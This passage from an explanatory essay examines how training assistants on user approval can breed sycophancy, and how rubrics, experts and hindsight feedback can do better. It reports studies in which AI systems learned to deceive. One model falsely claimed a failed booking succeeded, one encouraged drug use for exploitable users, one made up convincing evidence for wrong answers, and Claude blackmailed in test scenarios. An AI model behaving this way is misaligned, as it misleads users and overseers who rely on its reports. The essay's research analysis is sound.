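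Among users who had actually been led astray, those who had acted against their own values gave low approval, but those who had adopted false beliefs did not. When a message Claude had drafted to a partner or relative led to an argument or got the user blocked, the user could see that the message had backfired and that it came from Claude.

The users with false beliefs had also often acted on them. Some ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or friends. Most kept their false beliefs. In the most serious cases, users thought that relatives or government agencies were secretly watching them, and they took ordinary events, such as a technical fault, as further proof. They had seen the consequences but interpreted them in light of their false belief.

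Something similar could happen in an ordinary quarrel. Sharma and colleagues found that beliefs about what other people think and feel were most at risk of distortion, and that the assistant sometimes labelled a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". If the woman's assistant tells her that her brother is a narcissist, she may stop calling him. When he gets angry, she may take that as confirmation, and a month later she could be more grateful for the advice than she was at first.

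Such cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, the researchers found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% and of regretted actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations. The true numbers are probably higher, because the method only detects cases that users mention in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message may never return to say so. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so we can't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

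A later rating therefore corrects only for mistakes that users can notice and trace back to the answer. A developer whose program crashes on Tuesday knows that Monday's fix was bad. A patient who rests in a dark room and gets worse may also find out, but only after serious harm. A tenant who accepts the wrong deadline for the return of a deposit may get the money back late and never learn that they could legally have claimed it sooner.

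Waiting for the outcome can also mislead users when it depends partly on luck. If the parent takes ibuprofen with warfarin and doesn't bleed, the parent will have more confidence in a wrong answer. If an assistant correctly sends someone with a sudden, severe headache to hospital and it turns out to be a migraine, that person may resent the six-hour wait and give good advice a thumbs-down. A doctor who reads the conversation can judge the advice by what the assistant knew at the time. A pharmacist could have told the parent that evening that the answer about ibuprofen was wrong, while a month of waiting might never reveal the mistake.

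## What happens to approval as evidence when models are trained on it

A company that finds users mostly approve of good answers may decide to train its assistant on their approval. Training makes the assistant more likely to repeat whatever earned approval, which includes accuracy but also the reassuring tone that led users to approve of some wrong answers. Users may then approve of more wrong answers than before.

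This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. For example, a school's exam results may be a fair guide to what its pupils know until the school starts drilling them on past papers.

### Right and wrong answers

Suppose 70% of an assistant's answers are right, and users approve of 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, users approve of 630 of the 700 right ones and 180 of the 300 wrong ones. The approval rate is 81%, and an approved answer has a 78% chance of being right.

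The company now trains the assistant on approval. The assistant gets no better at the tasks, but its wrong answers become warmer and more confident, and users approve of 85% of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Approval of right answers | 90% | 90% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 60% | 85% |
| Overall approval | 81% | 88.5% |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 78% | 71% |
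| Chance that a disapproved answer is wrong | 63% | 39% |

The company sees approval rise by 7.5 percentage points, although accuracy hasn't changed. An approved answer is now barely more likely to be right than one picked at random. Answers with a thumbs-down are also less useful to an engineer looking for faults, because most of them used to be wrong and now most are right.

Training might also improve accuracy. If the share of right answers rose to 80% while approval of wrong ones rose to 85%, an approved answer would be right 81% of the time, which is better than before. But knowing that a user approved would add about one point to the chance that an answer is right, compared with eight points before training.

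### How much of a gain in approval is a gain in quality

Many answers are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. Suppose each draft of an answer gets an approval score with two parts:

approval = quality + appeal

Quality is how well the draft does the task, and appeal is everything else that makes people like it, such as flattery or a confident tone. Assume that the two are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If a developer picks a draft with above-average approval, the share of the extra approval that is extra quality is, on average,

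var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(appeal)).

"Var" means variance, a measure of how widely the drafts differ. If quality and appeal have equal variance, half of any gain in approval is a gain in quality. If appeal has four times the variance of quality, only a fifth of the gain in approval is a gain in quality.

Suppose the assistant writes ten drafts and the developer keeps the one with the most approval, where approval is the sum of a draft's quality and its appeal, which vary independently. If quality and appeal each have a standard deviation of one point, the chosen draft beats the average by about 2.2 points of approval and 1.1 points of quality. If appeal's standard deviation is two points instead, the chosen draft gains more approval, about 3.4 points, but less quality, about 0.7 points.

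Quality still improves in both cases because the example assumes that appealing drafts are no worse than others. When the user is mistaken, appealing drafts are often worse, because agreement is more pleasant to read than a correction. With the larger spread in appeal, picking drafts by approval would lower quality on average if the correlation between quality and appeal were below −0.5.

Unlike picking drafts, training also changes the assistant, which then writes new kinds of draft. If it learns new ways to please people faster than new ways to do the task well, its drafts vary more in appeal, and real improvement makes up an even smaller share of the gain in approval.

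### Why the loss vanishes in matters of taste

When someone wants a joke for their own amusement, whatever makes them enjoy it is part of what makes it a good joke for them. Because appeal is no longer separate from quality, its variance in the formula is zero, and the whole gain in approval is a gain in success. The table of right and wrong answers would also contain no approved failures for training to make more common, since a joke the user approves of hasn't failed.

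This holds only when the user's approval is itself the goal. When a user gives a thumbs-up to each chapter of a detective serial late at night, those ratings are only evidence of whether the user will be glad to have read it, and training a model on them can make them less reliable.

The same problem arises when a company trains on a reward model's predictions of approval. If the reward model gives high scores to anything that resembles jokes people liked in the past, training can raise the scores while users laugh less.

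### What reward models learn from raters

To study sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues examined choices that raters had made for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, so their approval reflected both quality and appeal.

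The researchers then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

For those hardest cases, the researchers also generated 4,096 answers to each misconception with a model instructed to agree. The answer that the reward model scored highest was sycophantic for about 75% of the misconceptions. A judge that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often passed over available truthful answers.

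Optimizing for these scores didn't always increase sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model, such mistakes became less common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and the model agrees with it in a share *p* of its answers before training. If the training is mild, they show that

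change in *p* ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β is the strength of the training. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn more on average, and less common if corrections do. The change is also largest when the model is undecided. With the same rewards, it would be about 13 times as large for a model that agrees half the time as for one that agrees 2% of the time. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average.

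Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user was wrong, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set of drafts made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make an assistant more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, which an average over all questions could hide.

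### An experiment that raised approval without accuracy

Reward models only imitate people's judgements. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises sycophancy research for not evaluating how people perceive models' answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did have people judge a model's work before and after training, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones.

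In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more money when they judged correctly.

| | Rise in overall approval | Approval of wrong answers before training | Approval of wrong answers after training |
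|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained model made up more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The earlier version's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

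The reward for programs came from an automatic check, not from approval. The check ran the two easiest tests for each problem, because the researchers had noticed that evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. An automatic check that tests as little as a hurried person does can therefore fail in much the same way.

Later work has cast doubt on the results for the story questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw only the beginning, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When the researchers reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

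The critics then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both that model and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original paper's first author told them that the information was left out deliberately, because human judges often don't see everything either. But the critics point out that the paper doesn't mention leaving it out.

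Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their correction mainly changes what the original experiment can show. The reward model in that experiment didn't have the story, so it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, and training could improve only how convincing the answers sounded. A company can avoid this problem by giving paid raters the documents they need. But the parent who asked about ibuprofen was in much the same position as the reward model.

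### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta tested this kind of training on real users, using heart reactions as the sign of approval. Han and colleagues first checked their reward model against ten versions of the company's assistant. Its average score for each version closely tracked how often users gave that version hearts (a correlation of 0.95), but Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts.

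The researchers then trained two new versions partly on the predicted hearts, with a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. Both versions, and a third that did not use hearts, were also trained on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each of the three answered at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
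|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which Meta trained on the choices of expert raters. If the score uses the standard scale, a drop of 0.25 means raters would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

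The new versions learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to get one. The most heavily trained version began to add phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Even the mildly trained version sometimes answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

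Some of the extra hearts probably reflect real enjoyment. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where the user's enjoyment may be a large part of the purpose. But someone who receives "Sending Love!" may send a heart back out of politeness. The experiment can't separate enjoyment from politeness, and hearts became a less reliable sign of enjoyment once models were trained to earn them.

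### Users who are easier to please

A model usually has no information about individual raters, so it can learn only habits that please raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to treat some of them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small Llama model on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users.

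In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to screen out harmful conversations during training, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of travelling.

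In another setting, simulated users described temptations such as drug use to an AI therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and to encourage their habits, while still giving the others sound advice.

A company would struggle to notice from its averages that a model was giving harmful answers to 2% of users. Even if every answer to those users were harmful, the share of good answers across all users would fall by at most two percentage points. The trained model also scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions lacked the details that set off the harmful behaviour.

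No real people took part, and the researchers decided how the vulnerable users would react. The study therefore shows what training can exploit if such users exist, but not how common they are. Users gave a thumbs-up at high rates in Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, which suggests that some such users do exist.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the fault

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 brought such a change to a product that, by the company's count, 500 million people used each week. In its fuller account, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this would be useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes this reward and other changes, including some to the model's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy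 in check.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's explanation, which the company calls an early assessment, doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. But the explanation fits the worked examples, in which training on approval increases both quality and whatever else people like.

None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Automatic behaviour tests generally looked good, safety tests focused on what malicious users might do, and some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Because OpenAI had just trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, good ratings in the small user trial could show that the training had worked but not that the answers were better. In the worked example, such a trial would have shown only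 the rise from 81% to 88.5%.

A short trial may also have measured users' reactions while the praise was still new. Someone may enjoy hearing once that their idea is brilliant but be tired of it by the end of the week. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

User feedback was still useful after the release. OpenAI monitored it along with early usage and internal signals, and within days saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. A company learns much more from a user's complaint that the assistant praises everything than from a missing thumbs-up.

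### Whether approval itself is to blame

The objection that these failures come from poor raters or crude training, and that approval itself is a perfectly good target, is partly right. If raters rejected every wrong answer, a warmer tone couldn't win approval for any of them. When Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the story, training on its scores made the answers much more accurate. Shapira and colleagues found that even ordinary reward models scored corrections higher than agreement on most questions.

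However, companies can only improve raters so far. The people in Sharma and colleagues' study, who had no internet access, usually preferred a good correction to a persuasive falsehood, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. A company could hire experts and give them more time, but it can't give its users the same expertise or time, and users often ask because they don't know the answer.

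A rater who recognises that a correction is accurate may still choose the reply that spares the user's feelings. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case where the reward model has unlimited data and the training works perfectly, agreement still increases wherever people prefer it strongly enough. In that case the preferences cause the problem, and better engineering wouldn't remove it.

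They also suspect that training on users' ratings produces more sycophancy than training on raters' choices, because a user who believes something false will tend to favour an answer that shares the belief. They haven't tested this, but if it's true, thumbs-ups should be treated with particular caution.

More powerful training could make matters worse. Williams and colleagues expect a better algorithm to find manipulative strategies more easily, because the manipulation results from imperfect feedback. At Meta, too, the heavier weight on hearts produced more hearts and a larger loss of helpfulness. Stronger training helps only to the extent that the reward tracks what the company wants.

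Another reply is that much sycophancy doesn't come from training on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

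When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while models with further training gave up correct ones much more often. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models. The main tests used small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger assistants may behave differently.

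A company that stopped training on approval would therefore probably still have a somewhat sycophantic assistant. But if agreeing with a mistaken user gets approval, training on approval will strengthen that habit, even if the model first picked it up from ordinary text.

The effect of training then depends heavily on whose approval the company uses. Training on a pharmacist's verdict on the ibuprofen answer would make the model less likely to repeat the mistake, but training on the parent's thumbs-up would make it more likely to give the next person who takes warfarin the same reassuring answer.

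## How training signals should differ between the two kinds of task

A company could train its assistant on a pharmacist's judgment of its answers to drug questions and on a parent's approval of its bedtime stories. To do this for millions of requests, it needs one way of scoring answers when the user's approval is the goal and another when approval is only evidence of success, and many answers need to be scored both ways.

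### Rewards for matters of taste

When someone wants a joke for their own amusement, the reward should come from that person's ratings. If 60% of users love puns and 40% can't stand them, training on everyone's pooled ratings will produce an assistant that makes puns with everyone, while an assistant that learns who likes puns can please nearly everyone. The company shouldn't settle the disagreement by majority vote or discard the minority's ratings as careless. Coyne gives similar advice for ratings that measure a community's attitudes.

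New users have given few ratings, so the company has to start from what other people like. A common statistical method moves gradually from the general average to the user's own:

predicted rating = (n × user's average + k × everyone's average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of puns the user has rated, and k sets how quickly the user's own ratings outweigh the general average. Suppose k is 5, people in general give puns 7 out of 10, and this user gives them 2. The predicted rating is 4.5 after five ratings and 2.5 after forty-five. Collecting more ratings also reduces the effect of any one given in a bad mood or out of politeness. Recent ratings should count for more than old ones, because tastes change.

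Some of the reward should also come later:

reward = (1 − d) × rating at the time + d × later rating

The weight d on the later rating can be close to zero for a limerick but should be much higher for a detective serial. Users might rate a serial full of cliffhangers 9 out of 10 each night but 4 a week later, and a calmer one 7 and then 8. The cliffhanger serial scores higher overall when d is 0.1 (8.5 against 7.1), but the calmer one scores higher when d is 0.7 (7.7 against 5.5).

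A serious drawback of personalised training is that an assistant can learn which users will reward harmful answers, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Limits on manipulation and on harm to other people should therefore stay separate from the enjoyment score. If a company only subtracts two points for cruelty, an office joke that scores 9 for enjoyment but humiliates a colleague ends up with 7, which still beats a kind joke that scores 6. A firm limit would rule out the cruel joke however much users enjoyed it. Anderson and colleagues also want constraints on harm to others, and on unfair differences in which users an assistant affirms or challenges.

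Some manipulation, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, is easy to identify in advance. A slow change in what users enjoy is harder to detect. The company can compare users' current tastes with what they said they wanted earlier and ask them whether they welcome the change.

### Rewards for matters of fact

When approval is only evidence of success, the main reward should come from something that can detect failure even when the user approves. Depending on the task, this can be an automatic test, an expert with enough time and the right tools, or a rubric (a list of criteria that experts write or approve). The user's rating is still useful, but only for what the user can judge.

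| Request | Main source of the reward | What to ask the user |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Tests that check the program's results as well as whether it runs | Did this fix the problem you meant? |
| Contract clause | Lawyers who know the relevant law and can look things up | Does it cover what the two of you agreed? |
| Photograph of a rash | A doctors' rubric and, where possible, the later diagnosis | Did you know what to do next? |
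| Tutoring | A test of the student's understanding some weeks later | Was the pace right, and was anything unclear? |

These questions are narrower than a thumbs-up, which combines the user's view of the tone, the clarity and the news itself, but they can't fully separate the three. A parent who has just learned that the tablets are safe may call the explanation clear partly out of relief. The company should therefore use such ratings only to choose between answers that have already passed the test or satisfied the expert.

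### How rubric rewards work

Experts can't read every answer an assistant writes in training, but a language model can apply their criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this developed at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. For each question, a strong language model reads a good reference answer, writes 7 to 20 criteria, and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The assistant then writes 16 answers to the question, a second model judges them against the criteria, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

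In one version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria.

A rubric for the parent's question about ibuprofen might look like this, using the paper's weights:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | Essential | 1.0 |
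| Avoids suggesting that a few tablets are harmless | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other pain relief | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses plain language | Optional | 0.3 |

The friendly answer that the parent liked earns 0.3 out of 2.9, or about 10%. But a plain-language answer that only suggested asking a pharmacist about other pain relief would earn 66% without mentioning the bleeding. Gunjal and colleagues warn that such fixed weights can be brittle. In their other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, although it is harder to see how the judge reached its mark.

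The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The single-mark version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on marks from a judge that had no rubric. On a multiple-choice test of advanced science, the relative gain was up to 7%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question.

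In a further experiment, the researchers trained on some of the HealthBench questions and tested the models on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

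Much of the improvement came from giving the judge a good answer to compare with, and the rubric added a smaller gain. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from, so experts still need to supply or check those answers. If a reference answer wrongly describes ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin, the rubric will probably repeat the mistake.

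### Tests and rubrics are proxies too

Critics can object that this just replaces one imperfect sign of success with another. A coding assistant can learn to pass a weak test without fixing the program. An assistant trained on a doctors' checklist might mention every warning sign in every answer, including signs of meningitis when the user has hay fever. Gunjal and colleagues also used the same model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge in both training and their main medical test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. This concern applies less to the gain on multiple-choice questions.

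Even a check against the right answer can miss errors in the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes researchers who penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is correct. It also cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

The objection is right that training can weaken any of these measures, but it also matters whether anyone can find and correct the errors. An engineer who finds a faulty program that passed the tests can add one that catches it, and a lawyer can add a missing criterion to a rubric. The parent can't improve their thumbs-up this way, since they would first need to know what the answer left out.

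Companies can also combine measures with different weaknesses. Flattery may please a user, but it won't help a program pass a unit test. If the test is weak, a program can pass it and still produce wrong totals that annoy the user. Complaints are therefore worth investigating even in tasks where the assistant isn't rewarded for praise.

For matters of taste, the danger is trusting a rubric over the user's reaction. If a rubric for bedtime stories rewards vivid imagery and a clear moral, the assistant may learn to write stories that satisfy the rubric's writer but bore the child. The child's boredom should then count as evidence against the rubric.

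### Hindsight feedback

Some failures become obvious once people see what happened next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to use that hindsight in training without making people live through the consequences. In their method, a user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates the likely outcome, and an evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that outcome.

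Ordinary feedback rewards an assistant for making users expect a good result, whether or not they get one. In hindsight feedback, the simulator is given what the user did but not what the assistant promised. An assistant that falsely calls a television high-resolution can still persuade someone to buy it, but the false claim doesn't improve the simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with a shopping assistant. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

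Training an assistant on immediate ratings from simulated customers raised satisfaction but lowered the average score for the purchases to below zero. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and the purchase score. The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of assistant.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
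|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings gave almost no sign that one assistant was much worse. But shopping is a favourable case, because customers could easily find out whether a television met their requirement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

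A simulation also can't supply knowledge that the simulator lacks. If the simulator wrongly predicts that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the simulated parent's back will feel better without any harm. Training would then reward the wrong answer, even though the assistant had no incentive to distort the forecast. Hindsight feedback is therefore most useful when the outcome is easy to predict from known facts, and a pharmacist should check the simulator before anyone uses it for medicine.

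### Credit for delayed results

Training on real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors but raises the credit-assignment problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later result. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her brother talks to an assistant forty times in a month and then reports that she and her brother have made up. One or more of the replies may have helped, or her brother may have phoned on his own initiative. If the company rewards all forty conversations, it also rewards any flattery they contained.

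As Anderson and colleagues explain, feedback becomes sparser and noisier the longer it is delayed. Training then tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement, even if the company's stated goal is the user's long-term good.

A rule of thumb for experiments shows how hard it is to learn from delayed results. To detect a difference reliably between two versions of an assistant, a company needs roughly

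people per version = 16 / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in standard deviations. If a new version improves people's situation after a month by 0.1 standard deviations, 1,600 people per version are enough. If changing one reply makes a difference of 0.01, the company needs 160,000 people for each wording, and very few replies are ever relevant to that many people.

Companies can therefore learn more from delayed results by comparing whole versions of an assistant than by rewarding single replies. They can also use these results to improve their rubrics. For example, a company could randomly vary whether its assistant ends career advice with a concrete next step. If people who got the step reported more progress a month later, the company could add it to the rubric and reward it in every conversation. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable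 Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes expert-guided rubrics as this kind of "dense" reward, which gives a model frequent feedback and not just a verdict at the end.

Credit is much easier to assign when the chain of events is short, as when a program crashes on the line the assistant changed.

### A frightened user with a sudden headache

A terrified user writes that they suddenly have the worst headache of their life and want to hear it is only a migraine. The assistant's advice has to be medically right, because such a headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. It also has to be clear and calm enough for a frightened person to follow.

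Doctors can write a rubric for the medical part. It must require the answer to tell the user to get emergency help now. Other criteria might cover explaining why, mentioning further warning signs and not claiming to have a diagnosis. For the other part, the company can ask users whether they understood what to do and felt taken seriously. Users shouldn't have to answer these questions during an emergency, so the company could ask them later or ask people who have had similar scares.

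The simplest way to combine the medical score and the user's rating is a weighted sum, with perhaps 70% of the weight on the medical score and 30% on the rating. The invented scores in the table compare that sum with a reward that is zero unless the answer meets the essential requirement.

| Answer | Medical score | User's rating | Weighted sum | Reward with the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
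| Warmly says it is a migraine and suggests lying down in a dark room | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Warmly lists the warning signs but suggests waiting until morning | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Curtly tells the user to call an ambulance | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Calmly tells the user to call an ambulance and explains why | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With approval alone, both dangerous answers would beat the two medically sound ones. The weighted sum picks the best answer but still ranks the advice to wait until morning above the curt, correct advice, because the user likes it much more. Requiring answers to recommend emergency help corrects that ranking, and the user's rating then decides between the two medically sound answers.

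The user's rating is useful here because tone affects whether people follow advice. Someone who feels dismissed may close the app and go to bed. But users might prefer correct advice that sounds less urgent, such as "it's probably nothing, but perhaps get it checked tonight". The doctors should therefore include the urgency in the essential requirement, so that a reassuring tone can't make up for a lack of it.

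### Whether one model can keep the signals apart

Even if the two rewards are well designed, they train the same model, so what it learns from one kind of task may affect the other. At Meta, Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, but putting more weight on hearts still lowered the helpfulness score. However, the prompts for the hearts reward came from ordinary use and weren't limited to matters of taste.

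The best-known evidence of such spillover is about tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the new replies, then asked them factual and medical questions. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions.

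The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. But most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

To check whether any further training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. This suggests warmth was responsible, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. None of these models had been trained on users' approval, so imitating a warm manner was enough to cause the damage.

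Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, this time including a version with the original replies. The models trained on that version got worse too. Llama-3.1-8B's score on questions about common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% whether the replies were original or warm. The researchers conclude that the main cause was training on conversations unlike the test questions.

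Both explanations may be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold comparison on much larger models, and only their smallest model lost general knowledge, so any further training may harm small models more. In either case, training intended to change only a model's manner can make its answers less accurate.

Shi and colleagues also trained the models to match their tone to the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm with mistaken users and warm for emotional support. They compared this with training on warm replies to the same requests. The table shows how much each kind of training changed a score for honesty under pressure, in percentage points.

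| Model | Warm for everything | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −23 | −8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 | +20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −13 | −6 |

Matching the tone was better for honesty in all three models, so even small models can learn to behave somewhat differently in different tasks. But the uniformly warm models did as well or better on medical multiple-choice questions, and matching the tone lowered Llama's score for writing code by 11 points. Llama still gave a sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time on a test designed to elicit one.

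Spillover can also help. Liang and colleagues trained their models only on shopping, but the version trained with hindsight feedback then made fewer things up on unrelated tests. The version trained with immediate feedback did slightly worse on average than the untrained model.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested an older Claude model in fictional situations where it could misbehave seriously, for instance by blackmailing someone. Training it on thousands of examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations unlike the test, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. Training on these conversations also improved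 behaviour on a broader audit, whereas training on situations like the test did not.

By contrast, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training carried over much better than other training. Developers can't yet assume that training will change a model's behaviour where they want it to and nowhere else.

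An assistant trained with two kinds of reward might learn a habit of pleasing people from stories and carry it over to drug questions. It might also learn to correct mistakes from medical questions, but fail to do so when a character in a role-play asks about a real medicine.

Teaching the model why the two kinds of task differ might help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models could then end up with different values after identical alignment training, depending on which documents they had read. If approval works the same way, a model that first learned why a thumbs-up is enough to show that a joke amused someone, but not that two drugs are safe together, might draw a better lesson from the same ratings.

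### Misclassified requests and changing conversations

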